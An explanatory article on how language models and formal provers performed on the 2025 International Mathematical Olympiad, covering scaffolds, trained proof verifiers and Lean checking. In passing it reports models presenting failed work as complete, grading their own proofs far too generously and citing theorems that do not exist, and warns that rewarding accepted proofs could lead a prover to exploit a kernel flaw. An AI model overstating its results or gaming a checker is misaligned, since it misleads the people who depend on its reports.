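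The function with f(4) = 16, f(n) = 1 for odd n and f(n) = 2 for all other even n obeys the rule and reaches the limit, so c = 4.

Chen started on the problem at about five in the morning, jet-lagged, and had written a full solution by six. Chen normally feels lucky to solve a Problem 3 or 6 within four and a half hours. Chen realized at once that the medal cutoffs would be high. Only two of the previous 25 Problem 3s were rated 25 or lower.

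Burnham notes that both companies' proofs follow the same path as Chen's, with minor variations. In the last step, Google's model uses 3 where Chen uses 5. Step 4 also comes from Google's proof and avoids a theorem about primes that Chen cites there. This is neat, but it resembles Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, so it is little evidence that the model had a new ability.

### Problem 6: even the answer is hard

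In Problem 6, Matilda places rectangular tiles of any size on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares. The tiles cannot overlap, and they must leave exactly one square uncovered in every row and every column. What is the smallest number of tiles she needs?

The natural first idea is to leave the diagonal bare and fill each row with a strip on either side of the bare square. This takes 4,048 tiles, or 6 on a 4-by-4 grid. But 5 are enough for the small grid. In this picture, each letter is a tile and the dots are bare squares:

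```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

It is easy to extend this pattern in a way that uses too many tiles. *IMO 2025 Q6*, a set of notes by someone who attempted the problem, repeats it at larger and larger scales, treating each 4-by-4 block as a single square of a bigger pattern. On a 16-by-16 grid, this method uses 25 tiles, which is fewer than the 30 that the diagonal takes but more than the minimum of 21. On the full grid, the program in the notes gives 3,379, while the correct answer is 2,112.

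Chen's notes give the formula n + 2√n − 3 when n is a perfect square, and 2,025 is 45². The solution enlarges the picture above instead of repeating it. In the enlarged version, 1,936 tiles like C, each 45 squares by 45, cover most of the grid, and another 176 tiles fill in the edges. Chen points out that the pattern is on the floor of the airport nearest to the exam.

Showing that no tiling uses fewer tiles takes a separate proof. Any tiling needs at least n + s + t − 3 tiles, where s is the number of bare squares in the longest chain going steadily down from left to right, and t is the number in the longest chain going steadily up. By the Erdős–Szekeres theorem, s × t is at least n, so for n = 2,025, s + t is at least 90 and any tiling needs at least 2,112 tiles. The diagonal has s = 2,025 and t = 1, and the same formula gives its 4,048 tiles. Proving that the formula holds for every arrangement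 takes a lot of work. In February 2026, Lean forum user lean-tom posted a full Lean solution that is about 4,700 lines long.

Burnham infers that no language model found the answer, 2,112, in 2025, since none received partial credit on the problem. He says hard Olympiad problems require some mix of general insight, invention and long chains of steps, and this one requires a lot of all three. He would have learned more from a somewhat easier problem of the same kind.

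Of the 630 contestants, 624 didn't solve Problem 6, so the models' failure to solve it is very weak evidence of how they compared with the students. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* took the models' 35 points as a sign that they could not yet match an extremely smart teenager. They did score lower than the five students with perfect scores.

### Had language models caught up with AlphaProof?

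The hardest problem AlphaProof solved, the 2024 functional equation, has a difficulty rating of 40, while the hardest that language models solved in July 2025 has a rating of 25. Burnham concluded that nobody could yet say language models had caught up. The 2025 exam had no problem rated 40 on which to test them.

This is an accurate reading of that July's results, but the 40 makes AlphaProof look stronger than it was. AlphaProof solved one problem rated 40 that happened to suit it, with a proof that Burnham himself had called "a complete grind", but it failed on the snail problem, which Chen rated only 35. Burnham also tried language models on the snail problem. The reasoning models made no progress even when he told them the answer, and the public version of Deep Think failed in all six attempts.

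Better evidence came later in 2025, when Google reported that the gold-level Deep Think had scored 32 on an altered version of the 2024 paper. The three easiest problems are worth 21 points in total, so at least 11 points must have come from the three that Chen rated 35, 40 and 45 in their original form. Each problem is worth 7 points, so Deep Think must have earned points on at least two of those three, which are in the range of difficulty that AlphaProof reached. A score on an altered old paper is less convincing than one on a new paper, though.

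The language models were clearly ahead under exam conditions, since AlphaProof had needed days of computing and people to translate the problems into formal language. But AlphaProof had still solved a harder problem on a new IMO exam than any other AI system had.

### What the ratings miss

All of these comparisons rely on one coach's opinion of what students find hard. *Report on the 65th Annual International Mathematical Olympiad* (Bajnok, Berman and Treviño, 2025) lists the 2024 scores for each problem, and they don't always match Chen's ratings. Problems 2 and 5 had almost the same number of complete solutions (156 and 154), but Chen rated them 25 and 35. Fewer students solved Problem 6 (five) than Problem 3 (eight), although Chen considers Problem 3 harder. Time pressure affects the scores, so they are not a perfect guide either.

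The order of difficulty can be quite different for machines. Problem 3 was the only 2025 problem that any released model solved consistently, and none solved Problem 1. This makes it risky to treat a rating of 25 as the level a model has reached. The July results are still weak evidence of a large advance, because the students' scores and the proofs also suggest that the first five problems were accessible.

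A stronger objection is that solving a problem once in several tries is different from handing in five complete proofs, with one submission for each. Suppose a system has the same chance of getting each proof right, independently of the others. It needs about an 87% chance on each problem to have an even chance of getting all five right. At 60%, which would still look impressive in a demonstration, it would get all five right only about 8% of the time.

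Burnham agrees that this was a real accomplishment. He finds it particularly interesting because mathematicians have very clear standards for what counts as a proof, even though no program can check one written in prose. If models can learn such standards, they may become reliable at other work that is hard to verify. However, the reliability is a property of the whole system, including any selection among internal attempts.

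### The same scores in another year

The IMO's cutoffs for gold, silver and bronze were 29, 22 and 16 points in 2024, and 35, 28 and 19 in 2025. Applying each year's cutoffs to the other year's AI score would not change either medal, but it would change how close each score is to the medal cutoffs.

| Score | With the 2024 cutoffs | With the 2025 cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2: 28 | Silver, one point short of gold | Silver, seven points short of gold and one point from bronze |
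| Each language model: 35 | Gold, with six points to spare | Gold, with no points to spare |

This makes the language models look better and the 2024 systems worse, but the cutoffs were higher in 2025 because the first five problems were easier. A more useful comparison keeps the ability fixed and changes the exam. Suppose a system gets full marks on every problem rated 25 or less and nothing on the others, which is all that the July results demonstrated. On the 2024 exam it would score 21, a bronze. Based on Chen's ratings and each year's cutoff, it would have won gold in only two of the 25 contests from 2000 to 2024 (2001 and 2012). If it could also solve every problem rated 30, like the one Deep Think had solved in May, it would have won gold in seven.

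Deep Think's score of 32 on the altered 2024 paper suggests that the real models could probably do somewhat better than this imaginary one. Chen was impressed by how much language models had improved in a year, but considers medal comparisons between people and computers more distracting than helpful, and advises readers who can follow the mathematics to try the problems instead.

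## Released models on the same six problems

OpenAI and Google reached gold level with unreleased models, using an undisclosed amount of computation. Their scores could reflect new training, more test-time compute, or both. Other researchers gave the same six problems to publicly available models, and the first results fell short of a bronze medal. But in the same month, two researchers reported that one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could solve five of the problems without further training when a program had it repeatedly check and correct its work.

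### Under 5% in March

In March 2025, most released models could hardly write an olympiad proof. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave models the six problems of that year's USAMO within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried each problem four times, and two judges with experience at or near IMO level marked every attempt out of 7. Seven of the eleven models they eventually tested averaged 2 points or fewer out of 42, and only one of those seven models' 168 attempts received full marks. The other four models, which the judges marked later, averaged between 8.0 and 12.6 points, mostly from the two easiest problems.

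These models struggled partly because developers had trained them to produce answers. Problem 5 concerned the rows of Pascal's triangle, such as 1, 2, 1. Contestants had to find every k for which the sum of the k-th powers of the numbers in row n is divisible by n + 1 for every n. Odd values of k fail in row 2, where the sum, 2 + 2^k, is not divisible by 3. The answer is all even k. One model, QwQ, worked out that every even number qualifies, but then concluded that the answer had to be a single integer and put only 2 in its answer box.

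The models also almost always presented their answers as complete solutions, whereas students usually know when they haven't solved a problem. They marked proofs poorly too, even when Petrov and colleagues gave three of them a marking scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while the human judges gave them 0.9. A program that relies on a judge like o3-mini will not find good proofs, however long it runs. o3-mini's successor, o4-mini, came much closer to the human marks but favoured proofs by OpenAI's models.

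These scores went out of date quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later account of the MathArena project.

### The best of 32 drafts

MathArena repeated the exercise on the 2025 IMO with much more computation, using a procedure described in *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025). For each answer, a model wrote 32 drafts and judged a knock-out tournament between them. Two human judges then independently marked the winning draft, using a marking scheme they had written. Each model answered each of the six problems four times, so it wrote 768 drafts in all. The table shows average marks and the cost of one attempt at all six problems.

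| Model | Total | Cost | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | $54 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | $108 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| o3 | 7.0 | $56 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | $26 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | $132 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 2.9 | $15 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

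GPT-5 scored 16 points, which is 38% of the total and three short of a bronze medal. OpenAI released it after the contest, so it may have seen the problems. Among the models that certainly hadn't, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 13.3 points. Grok 4 often gave an answer with hardly any explanation. When Gemini could not find a proof, it sometimes cited theorems that do not exist.

One of the judges looked through some of the raw drafts and guessed that the models would have scored below 10% without the tournament. This is only an impression, but selection could make that much difference. If 5% of a model's drafts are correct, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 32 is. If only 1% are correct, the chance falls to about 27%. The model then has to recognize the correct draft. Selection can't help if every draft is wrong, which probably happened on Problem 6 and nearly every time on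 Problem 2.

Epoch AI estimated that the tournament used 10 to 100 times as much computation as a single attempt, and took the results as a sign that extra computation alone can get a model much of the way to gold. That interpretation seems generous, since 13.3 points is well under half of the 35 needed for gold.

### Draft, check and correct

Selection throws away 31 drafts, including any that were nearly right. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a scaffold that repairs drafts instead. They had noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of room. It can use at most 32,768 tokens of thinking per request, and proving even a trivial fact may take a few thousand. On an IMO problem, the first draft almost always used up the whole allowance. The scaffold spreads the work over many requests:

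1. **Draft.** The model writes a solution. Its instructions put rigour ahead of finding the answer, and tell it to present partial results if it can't find a complete proof.
2. **Self-improve.** The model reviews and continues its own work, with a fresh allowance of thinking.
3. **Verify.** The model receives the solution with new instructions to act as a strict marker. It goes through the steps one by one and lists the faults without trying to fix them.
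4. **Review.** The model can check this list and delete any complaints that are mistaken. This step is optional.
5. **Correct.** The model revises the solution using the list, and the program returns to step 3.
6. **Accept or reject.** The program accepts a solution only if it passes verification five times. It gives up if serious faults keep appearing.

Gemini does every job, without web search or code. The verifier's instructions separate critical errors from gaps in the justification. Concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D is a critical error, because 5 > 4 and 3 > 1 but 5 − 3 < 4 − 1. Swapping a limit and an integral without explaining why this is allowed is a gap, because the conclusion may still be true. After a critical error, the verifier skips everything that depends on it. After a gap, it treats the step as true and continues checking, so one list of problems can cover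 the whole proof.

Huang and Yang report that the scaffold solved Problems 1 to 5. On Problem 6, the tiling problem, Gemini answered 4,048, the number of tiles needed when the bare squares lie on the diagonal. Its attempted proof assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the bare squares in its rows. The five-tile pattern for the small grid is a counterexample, because its central tile covers two rows, with the bare square to its right in one row and to its left in the other.

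### The hints

In the first version of this work, the prompts included hints for two problems, suggesting mathematical induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry (using coordinates) for Problem 2. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a round-up of reactions, records an early complaint that the researchers had added many steps and published only the concepts behind them. The researchers replied that the prompts were very general and promised to release an automatic version soon.

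"Use induction" is advice that any trained student would think of. But on Problem 1 it is close to the whole idea, since the obvious proof removes one side of the triangle at a time until only the smallest case is left. The hint also saves the model from working through other approaches that lead nowhere. Huang and Yang argued that the hints only reduced the amount of searching. In the third version of the paper they removed them, left the code unchanged and still obtained both proofs, at a higher but unspecified computational cost. That largely settles the dispute about hints in their favour. The fourth version, from October 2025, reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 also solved the first five problems in the same scaffold without hints. (It gives the score as about 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%.)

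Selection is a more serious concern than contamination, which was unlikely because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the contest. Huang and Yang worked on problems whose solutions were already public, ran the procedure "some number of times" to get a correct proof, and checked the results themselves. Epoch AI pointed out that nobody had registered the test in advance or verified it independently. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, each submitted one proof per problem.

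### Two outside tests

MathArena tried the scaffold on a new exam, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. Huang and Yang had published their code before the exam, so they could not have tuned it to the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% by itself, which would have put it 92nd among 434 human participants. With the scaffold, it scored 94.5% and would have come third. This is much better evidence than the IMO run, although the questions cover undergraduate material and Gemini could already do more than half of them without the scaffold.

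The scaffold did poorly on a harder test, the 30 advanced problems of Google's IMO-ProofBench, where human experts gave it only 24%. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 28 of these problems, the scaffold produced a solution that passed its own verifier five times in a row, but most of these solutions were completely wrong. Huang and Yang had written, based on experience rather than measurement, that their verifier seldom missed a critical error.

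When Dang and colleagues ran the scaffold themselves, the verifier passed one solution that was explicitly labeled incomplete, with two partial results proved but the last step unfinished. They attribute such failures to a loophole in the verifier's instructions, which ask for a list of unjustified steps. A partial proof with its gaps acknowledged may not have any.

Dang and colleagues' broader explanation is that the solver keeps revising until the verifier finds no more errors. By then the proof may be correct, or its errors may only have become harder to detect. They call the second case a "cognitive well". It is probably less of a problem when the model's first drafts are nearly right, as many of Gemini's must have been on the university exam.

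They remedy this by taking a doubtful step out of the proof and turning it into a separate problem. Copies of the model that haven't been given the proof try to prove both the step and its opposite. In the failed proof of Problem 6, the doubtful step would be the claim that no tile can have bare squares on both sides, which a copy could refute just by drawing a small grid. The program then passes this result to the next round of solvers as a reason to abandon the old approach.

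With this method, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55% on the same 30 problems, as graded by a program that had the reference solutions. When Dang and colleagues removed the separate problems and let the model use up to 2.1 million tokens per problem on ordinary drafting and checking, as many as the full method had used on its hardest problem, it scored only 34.3%. The improvement therefore came from how the program used its computation rather than how much it used.

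### DeepSeekMath-V2

Huang and Yang's verifier was an ordinary model with strict instructions. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a verifier specifically to judge proofs, then used it to train a model that writes them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first had mathematicians score sample proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors, and 0 if they had a fatal error. The verifier lists a proof's faults and predicts the mathematician's score. Its reward is 1 minus the difference between the two scores, so giving a 1 to a proof that deserves 0.5 earns 0.5.

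The verifier can earn all of this reward by giving a bad proof the right low score and inventing the reasons. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's criticisms. It checks whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

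The proof-writing model, called the generator, has to write an assessment of its own proof as well. Leaving aside a requirement about format, its reward is

> 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its assessment)

The verifier supplies the score of the proof, and the meta-verification rates the assessment. With a perfect assessment for each honest answer, the rewards work out as follows:

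| Proof | If the model admits the faults | If it claims the proof is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal error | 0.24 | 0 |
| Minor errors | 0.62 | at most 0.50 |
| Complete | – | 1 |

A generator that always claims success, as nearly all the models did in March, loses reward whenever it is wrong. A generator gets more reward for admitting an error than for hiding it, and even more for fixing it.

DeepSeek repeated the process, using the improved generator's proofs as harder training material for the verifier. Scoring these proofs by hand would have been slow, so the verifier examined each one many times, and meta-verification confirmed or rejected the faults it found. In the last two rounds, this automated scoring replaced the human experts entirely.

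The finished model also used a lot of test-time compute. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, a total of 4,096 checks before any revision. It then rewrote the best proofs to address the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Dang and colleagues put the maximum at 8 billion tokens, or about $3,000, per problem.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved Problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 IMO, according to experts who marked its highest-scoring proofs. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Unlike the gold-level models from OpenAI and Google, it was available to download and run.

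These exams were already old when the paper appeared in November 2025, and DeepSeek had collected its 17,503 training problems from an online olympiad community, so contamination is a more serious possibility than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeekMath-V2 also scored close behind the gold-level Deep Think on the advanced proofs of IMO-ProofBench. That score is more convincing evidence because Google had only just published the benchmark and most of its advanced problems were new or altered. It makes the IMO result at least believable.

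### A small model with a large budget

DeepSeekMath-V2 has 685 billion parameters. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 4 billion, starting from an open model in Alibaba's Qwen family. They first trained it to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. They then used reinforcement learning, in which another model graded its proofs from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had written for each problem. In the last part of the reinforcement learning, they trained it to work in short stretches, summarize its progress and continue from the summary.

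*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) explains a scaffold that QED-Nano can also use for difficult problems. The model first writes a set of proofs independently. It then writes a new set, merging a few randomly chosen old proofs to make each new one, and repeats this for several rounds. Finally, it compares the proofs in pairs until one is left. Merging can combine the good first half of one proof with the good second half of another to make a complete proof, which a simple tournament cannot do.

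| Version | IMO-ProofBench | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 20.4% | – |
| After imitating proofs | 39.5% | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 93,690 |
| With the scaffold | 56.9% | 2,045,764 |

Training roughly doubled the score, and the scaffold added another 17 points but used about 22 times as many tokens. Reinforcement learning seems to have had almost no effect on these six problems, but it raised the score on a different set of proof problems from 33.3% to 44.9%.

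With the scaffold, QED-Nano came close to DeepSeekMath-V2 (57.9%) and Gemini 3 Pro (58.7%) in the same comparison, though those two apparently had no scaffold. QED-Nano also depended on larger models for its example proofs and marking schemes, so more work went into it than its small size suggests. Qu and colleagues excluded all 2025 competitions from the training problems.

Gemini 3 Pro marked the results. A human checker agreed with most of the marks in a sample, but not with those for QED-Nano's proof of Problem 2 from the 2025 IMO. The model had tried to solve this geometry problem by long calculation. The checker found an algebraic error and too many gaps, and judged the proof incorrect.

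### How much of the gold was training?

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the closest comparison because it belongs to the same generation as Google's gold-level model, Deep Think. On the 30 advanced proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24% in Huang and Yang's scaffold and 55% in the later one by Dang and colleagues, while the gold-level Deep Think scored 65.7%. The better scaffold closed about three quarters of the gap without changing the model. This estimate is rough because a program graded the 55% result, while people graded the other two, and Dang and colleagues could see the benchmark while developing their method. Deep Think also used an unknown amount of parallel computation.

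Even so, a publicly available model probably had much of the ability behind the 2025 gold medals, which fits the argument that the five problems required nothing very new. But that ability was hard to draw out. MathArena's tournament took Gemini to 13.3 points, and the scaffold that reportedly reached 35 could not reliably recognize its own failures on harder problems. OpenAI's model may have needed less of this help, since its developers said they had found a way to train directly on tasks that are hard to verify. Nobody can make the same comparison for OpenAI because it has not released a version of the underlying model.

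Better-trained models score higher even when the scaffold stays the same. In the scaffold by Dang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55% and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, scored 87.6%, at an average cost of about $9 per problem. That gain is about as large as the one from the better scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, scored 23.8% in a single attempt and 85.7% in the scaffold. More computation would have done little for the models of March 2025, which could seldom write a correct proof and could not reliably recognize one. By early 2026, models could do both often enough that a few dollars of checking produced results that had recently cost thousands of dollars.

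## Formal provers on the 2025 problems

Two companies used formal provers in July 2025, and both eventually proved the same five problems. ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, completed four solutions by the deadline for AI systems and the fifth some days later. Harmonic, a start-up, announced all five on 28 July. Each used Lean for four problems and a separate geometry program for Problem 2.

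### Thirty points by the deadline

ByteDance entered its system, Seed-Prover, at the IMO's invitation. The company's research group reports an IMO-certified score of 30 points, with 2, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 0 on Problems 1 to 6 (ByteDance Seed, 2025). That score earned silver in 2025 but would have earned gold in 2024 or 2026.

The geometry program proved Problem 2 in two seconds. Seed-Prover finished Problem 5 within a day and needed three days each for Problems 3 and 4. On Problem 1, about sunny lines, it had the right construction but no proof by the 18 July deadline. Four more days of searching produced a 4,000-line proof, which would have brought the score to 35 had it come in time. The abstract of ByteDance's paper, *Seed-Prover* (2025), gives the total as five problems solved, but the paper's results table lists Problem 1 as post-competition.

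Harmonic's system, Aristotle, has no official score. In *Harmonic* (Meiburg, 2025), a thread on the Lean users' forum, the mathematician Emily Riehl asked how long the whole process had taken. Nobody from the company answered her question there, and its paper gives no times either.

| | Seed-Prover | Aristotle | OpenAI's and Google's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 2–5, and 1 after the deadline | 1–5 | 1–5 |
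| Score | 30, certified by the IMO | None official; five solutions are worth 35 | 35 |
| Time | Three days, plus four for Problem 1 | Not published | 4.5 hours per paper |
| Problem statements | Translated by people | Translated by people | Official wording |
| Proofs checked by | Lean and a geometry engine | Lean and a geometry engine | People |
| Announced | 23 July | 28 July | 19 and 21 July |

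All five non-geometry problems required an answer as well as a proof. In both companies' systems, a language model proposed the answers, and the Lean prover received a theorem that already included the answer. Joseph Myers called this "easy mode". Tudor Achim, who runs Harmonic, replied that a separate system had found the answers and passed on none of its reasoning.

Myers had also asked the companies to agree on one Lean version of the problems. In *IMO 2025 problem statements* (Myers, 2025), he warned before any results were out that those who refused would have "earned criticism for evading comparability". He believed the IMO was ready to supply one, but the companies all wanted the problems in English, so ByteDance and Harmonic each wrote their own Lean versions. The choice of translation could matter on Problem 1, which can be stated with lines in the plane or with a finite set of whole-number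 points. Ralph Furman, another forum user, wondered whether the finite version was easier to prove.

### Aristotle: a plan in prose, a search in Lean

Aristotle starts with an ordinary prose proof, which may be wrong. Harmonic's paper, *Aristotle* (2025), describes the procedure:

1. A language model writes a prose proof of the theorem.
2. It splits the proof into lemmas, small statements that build on each other and have very short proofs.
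3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean and corrects them when Lean reports errors.
4. A search program tries to prove each lemma, and then the theorem with the help of the proved lemmas.
5. If the theorem is still unproved, the model keeps the proved lemmas, writes new ones and tries again. It has to consider both that the plan was wrong and that the steps were too big.

For example, a plan to show that n(n + 1) is always even might treat even and odd n separately. In Lean, the plan looks like this:

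```lean
lemma even_case (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := sorry
lemma odd_case (n : ℕ) (h : Odd n) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := sorry

theorem always_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  rcases Nat.even_or_odd n with h | h
  · exact even_case n h
  · exact odd_case n h
```

The word `sorry` marks a missing proof. Lean can already confirm that the theorem follows from the two lemmas, so only the lemmas remain.

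The search in step 4 resembles AlphaProof's. A model of more than 200 billion parameters chooses the moves, and the search treats positions that differ only superficially as one. When a tactic splits a goal into several, it works on the hardest first, since failing to prove one makes proofs of the others useless. It can also try to prove the opposite of a goal, which lets it abandon false lemmas. Like AlphaProof, Aristotle kept training on its own attempts during the contest.

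Problem 4 shows what Lean adds to a prose plan. Each term of a sequence is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the previous term. A sequence starting at 10 continues with 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 and 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, then stops because 7 has only one proper divisor. Contestants had to find every starting number for which the sequence never stops.

One of Aristotle's prose proofs included the claim that a sequence that falls becomes strictly decreasing, and that it can go on forever only if it eventually becomes constant. But a strictly decreasing sequence is never constant. The surrounding text used "decreasing" in three different senses. The underlying idea was sound, and Aristotle repaired the argument when it had to write the proof in Lean.

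Harmonic built a faster geometry engine modeled on AlphaGeometry's. By itself, with diagrams prepared in advance, it solves 17 of AlphaGeometry's 30 test problems, compared with 14 for the original engine. One addition is a table of squared lengths, which lets the engine use Pythagoras's theorem.

### Seed-Prover: lemmas and error messages

Seed-Prover reasons at length, then writes a whole Lean proof rather than searching tactic by tactic. It puts the lemmas before the main theorem, and Lean checks them separately, so one mistake doesn't waste the rest. The model then revises its proof using Lean's error messages, the lemmas that passed and a summary of its last attempt.

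*Seed-Prover* describes three levels of test-time compute. At the light level, the model makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each up to 8 to 16 times, which takes an hour or two. This was enough to solve Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO. Without revision, the model needed a budget of 8,192 attempts to solve it.

The medium level gives each difficult lemma a light run of its own. It solved Problem 5 of 2025.

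The other three non-geometry problems needed the heavy level. At this level, Seed-Prover first proposes about 5,000 conjectures that aren't tied to any one approach. For a problem about an unknown function, it might propose that the function never takes the same value twice. It then tries to prove or disprove every conjecture, and after several days it has a few thousand facts. It ranks these and uses the best few hundred in a medium run. Facts that it proved in only a few of its attempts are often the crucial ones.

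This looks like a remedy for AlphaProof's failure to establish such general facts on Problem 6 of 2024. At the heavy level, Seed-Prover also proved Problem 2 of 2017, which has a MOHS rating of 40, as high as any problem AlphaProof solved in 2024. However, that problem is old and has published solutions. Seed-Prover solved 121 of 155 past IMO problems outside geometry, but only 7 of the 14 in combinatorics.

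### How much of the planning is in prose?

AlphaProof's search had no written plan, so the network had to do any planning internally as it chose each tactic. Aristotle also searches step by step, but it has a prose proof to follow, and its model generates reasoning in prose before each step. Seed-Prover does not use this search and reasons before it writes Lean, although its heavy level collects facts without an overall plan.

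ByteDance moved further towards prose proofs in December 2025. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a system of three models. The first writes a complete prose proof, the second turns it into a Lean sketch like the one above, and the third proves the lemmas in parallel, with tools for searching mathlib and running Python. The prose model also looks for false lemmas, because ByteDance found that this took less compute than disproving them in Lean. If a lemma is too hard, the system writes a prose proof of it and uses that proof to split the lemma into smaller ones.

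The new system solved the same five problems of the 2025 IMO much faster:

| Problem | Seed-Prover, July | Seed-Prover 1.5, December |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four days beyond the deadline | 16.5 hours |
| 2 (geometry engine) | 2 seconds | Under a minute |
| 3 | Three days | 5 hours |
| 4 | Three days | 8 hours |
| 5 | Within a day | 1 hour |
| 6 | Not solved | Not solved |

It also solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam within nine hours. On a collection of older Putnam problems, it solved 87.9% using 10 days of processor time per problem, while AlphaProof had solved 56.1% using about 500 days per problem. The two companies used different chips, so the comparison of processor time is rough, but the gap is too large for the chips alone to explain.

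Justin Asher, a forum user, measured Aristotle's proof of Problem 1 at 96,000 characters, compared with 6,400 for AlphaProof's proof of the much shorter Problem 1 of 2024. Myers still found the new proofs much more readable, partly because they include explicit intermediate claims.

### What Lean's acceptance guarantees

Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the intended statement (Lean Language Reference, *Validating a Lean Proof*).

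Problem 3 shows how a translation could go wrong. Its rule is that f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a). In Lean's natural numbers, any negative difference becomes 0, which every number divides. If a translator used them here, the function f(n) = n² would obey the rule, because b^a is never greater than (b²)^(a²). This function outgrows every multiple of n, so a system could prove that the constant c in the question does not exist, and Lean would accept the proof. The correct answer is 4. Harmonic's paper states the rule in terms of remainders, which avoids the subtraction.

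People translated the 2025 contest problems, and their translations are public, so others can check them for such mistakes. The risk is greater when a machine translates. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) tested Aristotle on 823 textbook problems. The system produced a verified proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its translations had the right meaning.

A prover that can disprove statements catches some bad translations. *Euclean* (2026) reports a trial of Aristotle on 100 machine-translated geometry problems. Aristotle proved 25 and left 19 undecided, and the other 56 were excluded as false or trivially mistranslated. But disproof cannot catch a mistranslation that is still a true statement.

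Even a faithful translation of a problem can differ from what its author intended. In November 2025, Aristotle proved a version of Problem 124 from mathematician Paul Erdős's list of questions. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result, though nobody had noticed until Aristotle solved it.

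People also disputed whether Harmonic's IMO proofs were fully formal. Its proofs of Problems 3 and 4 use `native_decide`, a tactic that runs a calculation as an ordinary compiled program, and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. One use confirms that 8 is the third power of 2. Kim Morrison checked all the uses by hand and found them correct. Myers objected that a proof that needs a person's review is informal. By that standard, only Aristotle's proofs of Problems 1 and 5 were formally verified in July 2025. Achim had already said that Harmonic could switch the tactic off with little loss of performance, which seems plausible given how simple the calculations were.

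Bhavik Mehta pointed out in the same thread that the theorems in Harmonic's solution files did not exactly match those in its separate statement files. Lean now has a tool called comparator that checks for such mismatches, and the Lean manual recommends it for any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed.

The kernel can have bugs as well. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records a July 2026 fix for a flaw that would have let a malicious program prove anything, even under comparator. A prover is unlikely to trigger such a flaw by accident, but rewarding a system for every accepted proof could lead it to find one.

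None of these checks applies to Problem 2. In *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours* (Zheng, 2025), Wang Jingting explained that AlphaGeometry's proofs assume the points are arranged as in a computed diagram, for example with two of them on the same side of a line. A Lean proof would also have to establish that arrangement, so Myers counts such solutions as informal.

### Had prose defeated formal search?

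After Google's announcement, Kunvar Thaman wrote in *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025) that the old assumption that a formal system would win had "turned out to be weak". This is right under exam conditions. OpenAI's and Google's models each scored 35 points with the same question paper and time limit as the students, while Seed-Prover had 30 after three days and needed people to translate the problems. Even Seed-Prover 1.5 solved only Problems 2 and 5 in less than four and a half hours, and those 14 points would not have earned a bronze medal. ByteDance's researchers wrote of a "heavy performance tax" on formal proof, but concluded that it was still worth pursuing because Lean's verdicts are such a reliable training signal.

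Ignoring the time limit, formal and natural-language systems did almost equally well. Both solved the same five problems by the end of July, and neither solved the sixth. The formal systems also relied on prose for much of their planning, so the 2025 results are better evidence against searching without a written plan than against formal proof.

The two methods can also be used together on the same problem. In January 2026, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) described a proof by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle working together. Sothanaphan called #728 the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved autonomously by AI. The proof was in Lean, and Sothanaphan translated it back into prose so that more mathematicians could read it.

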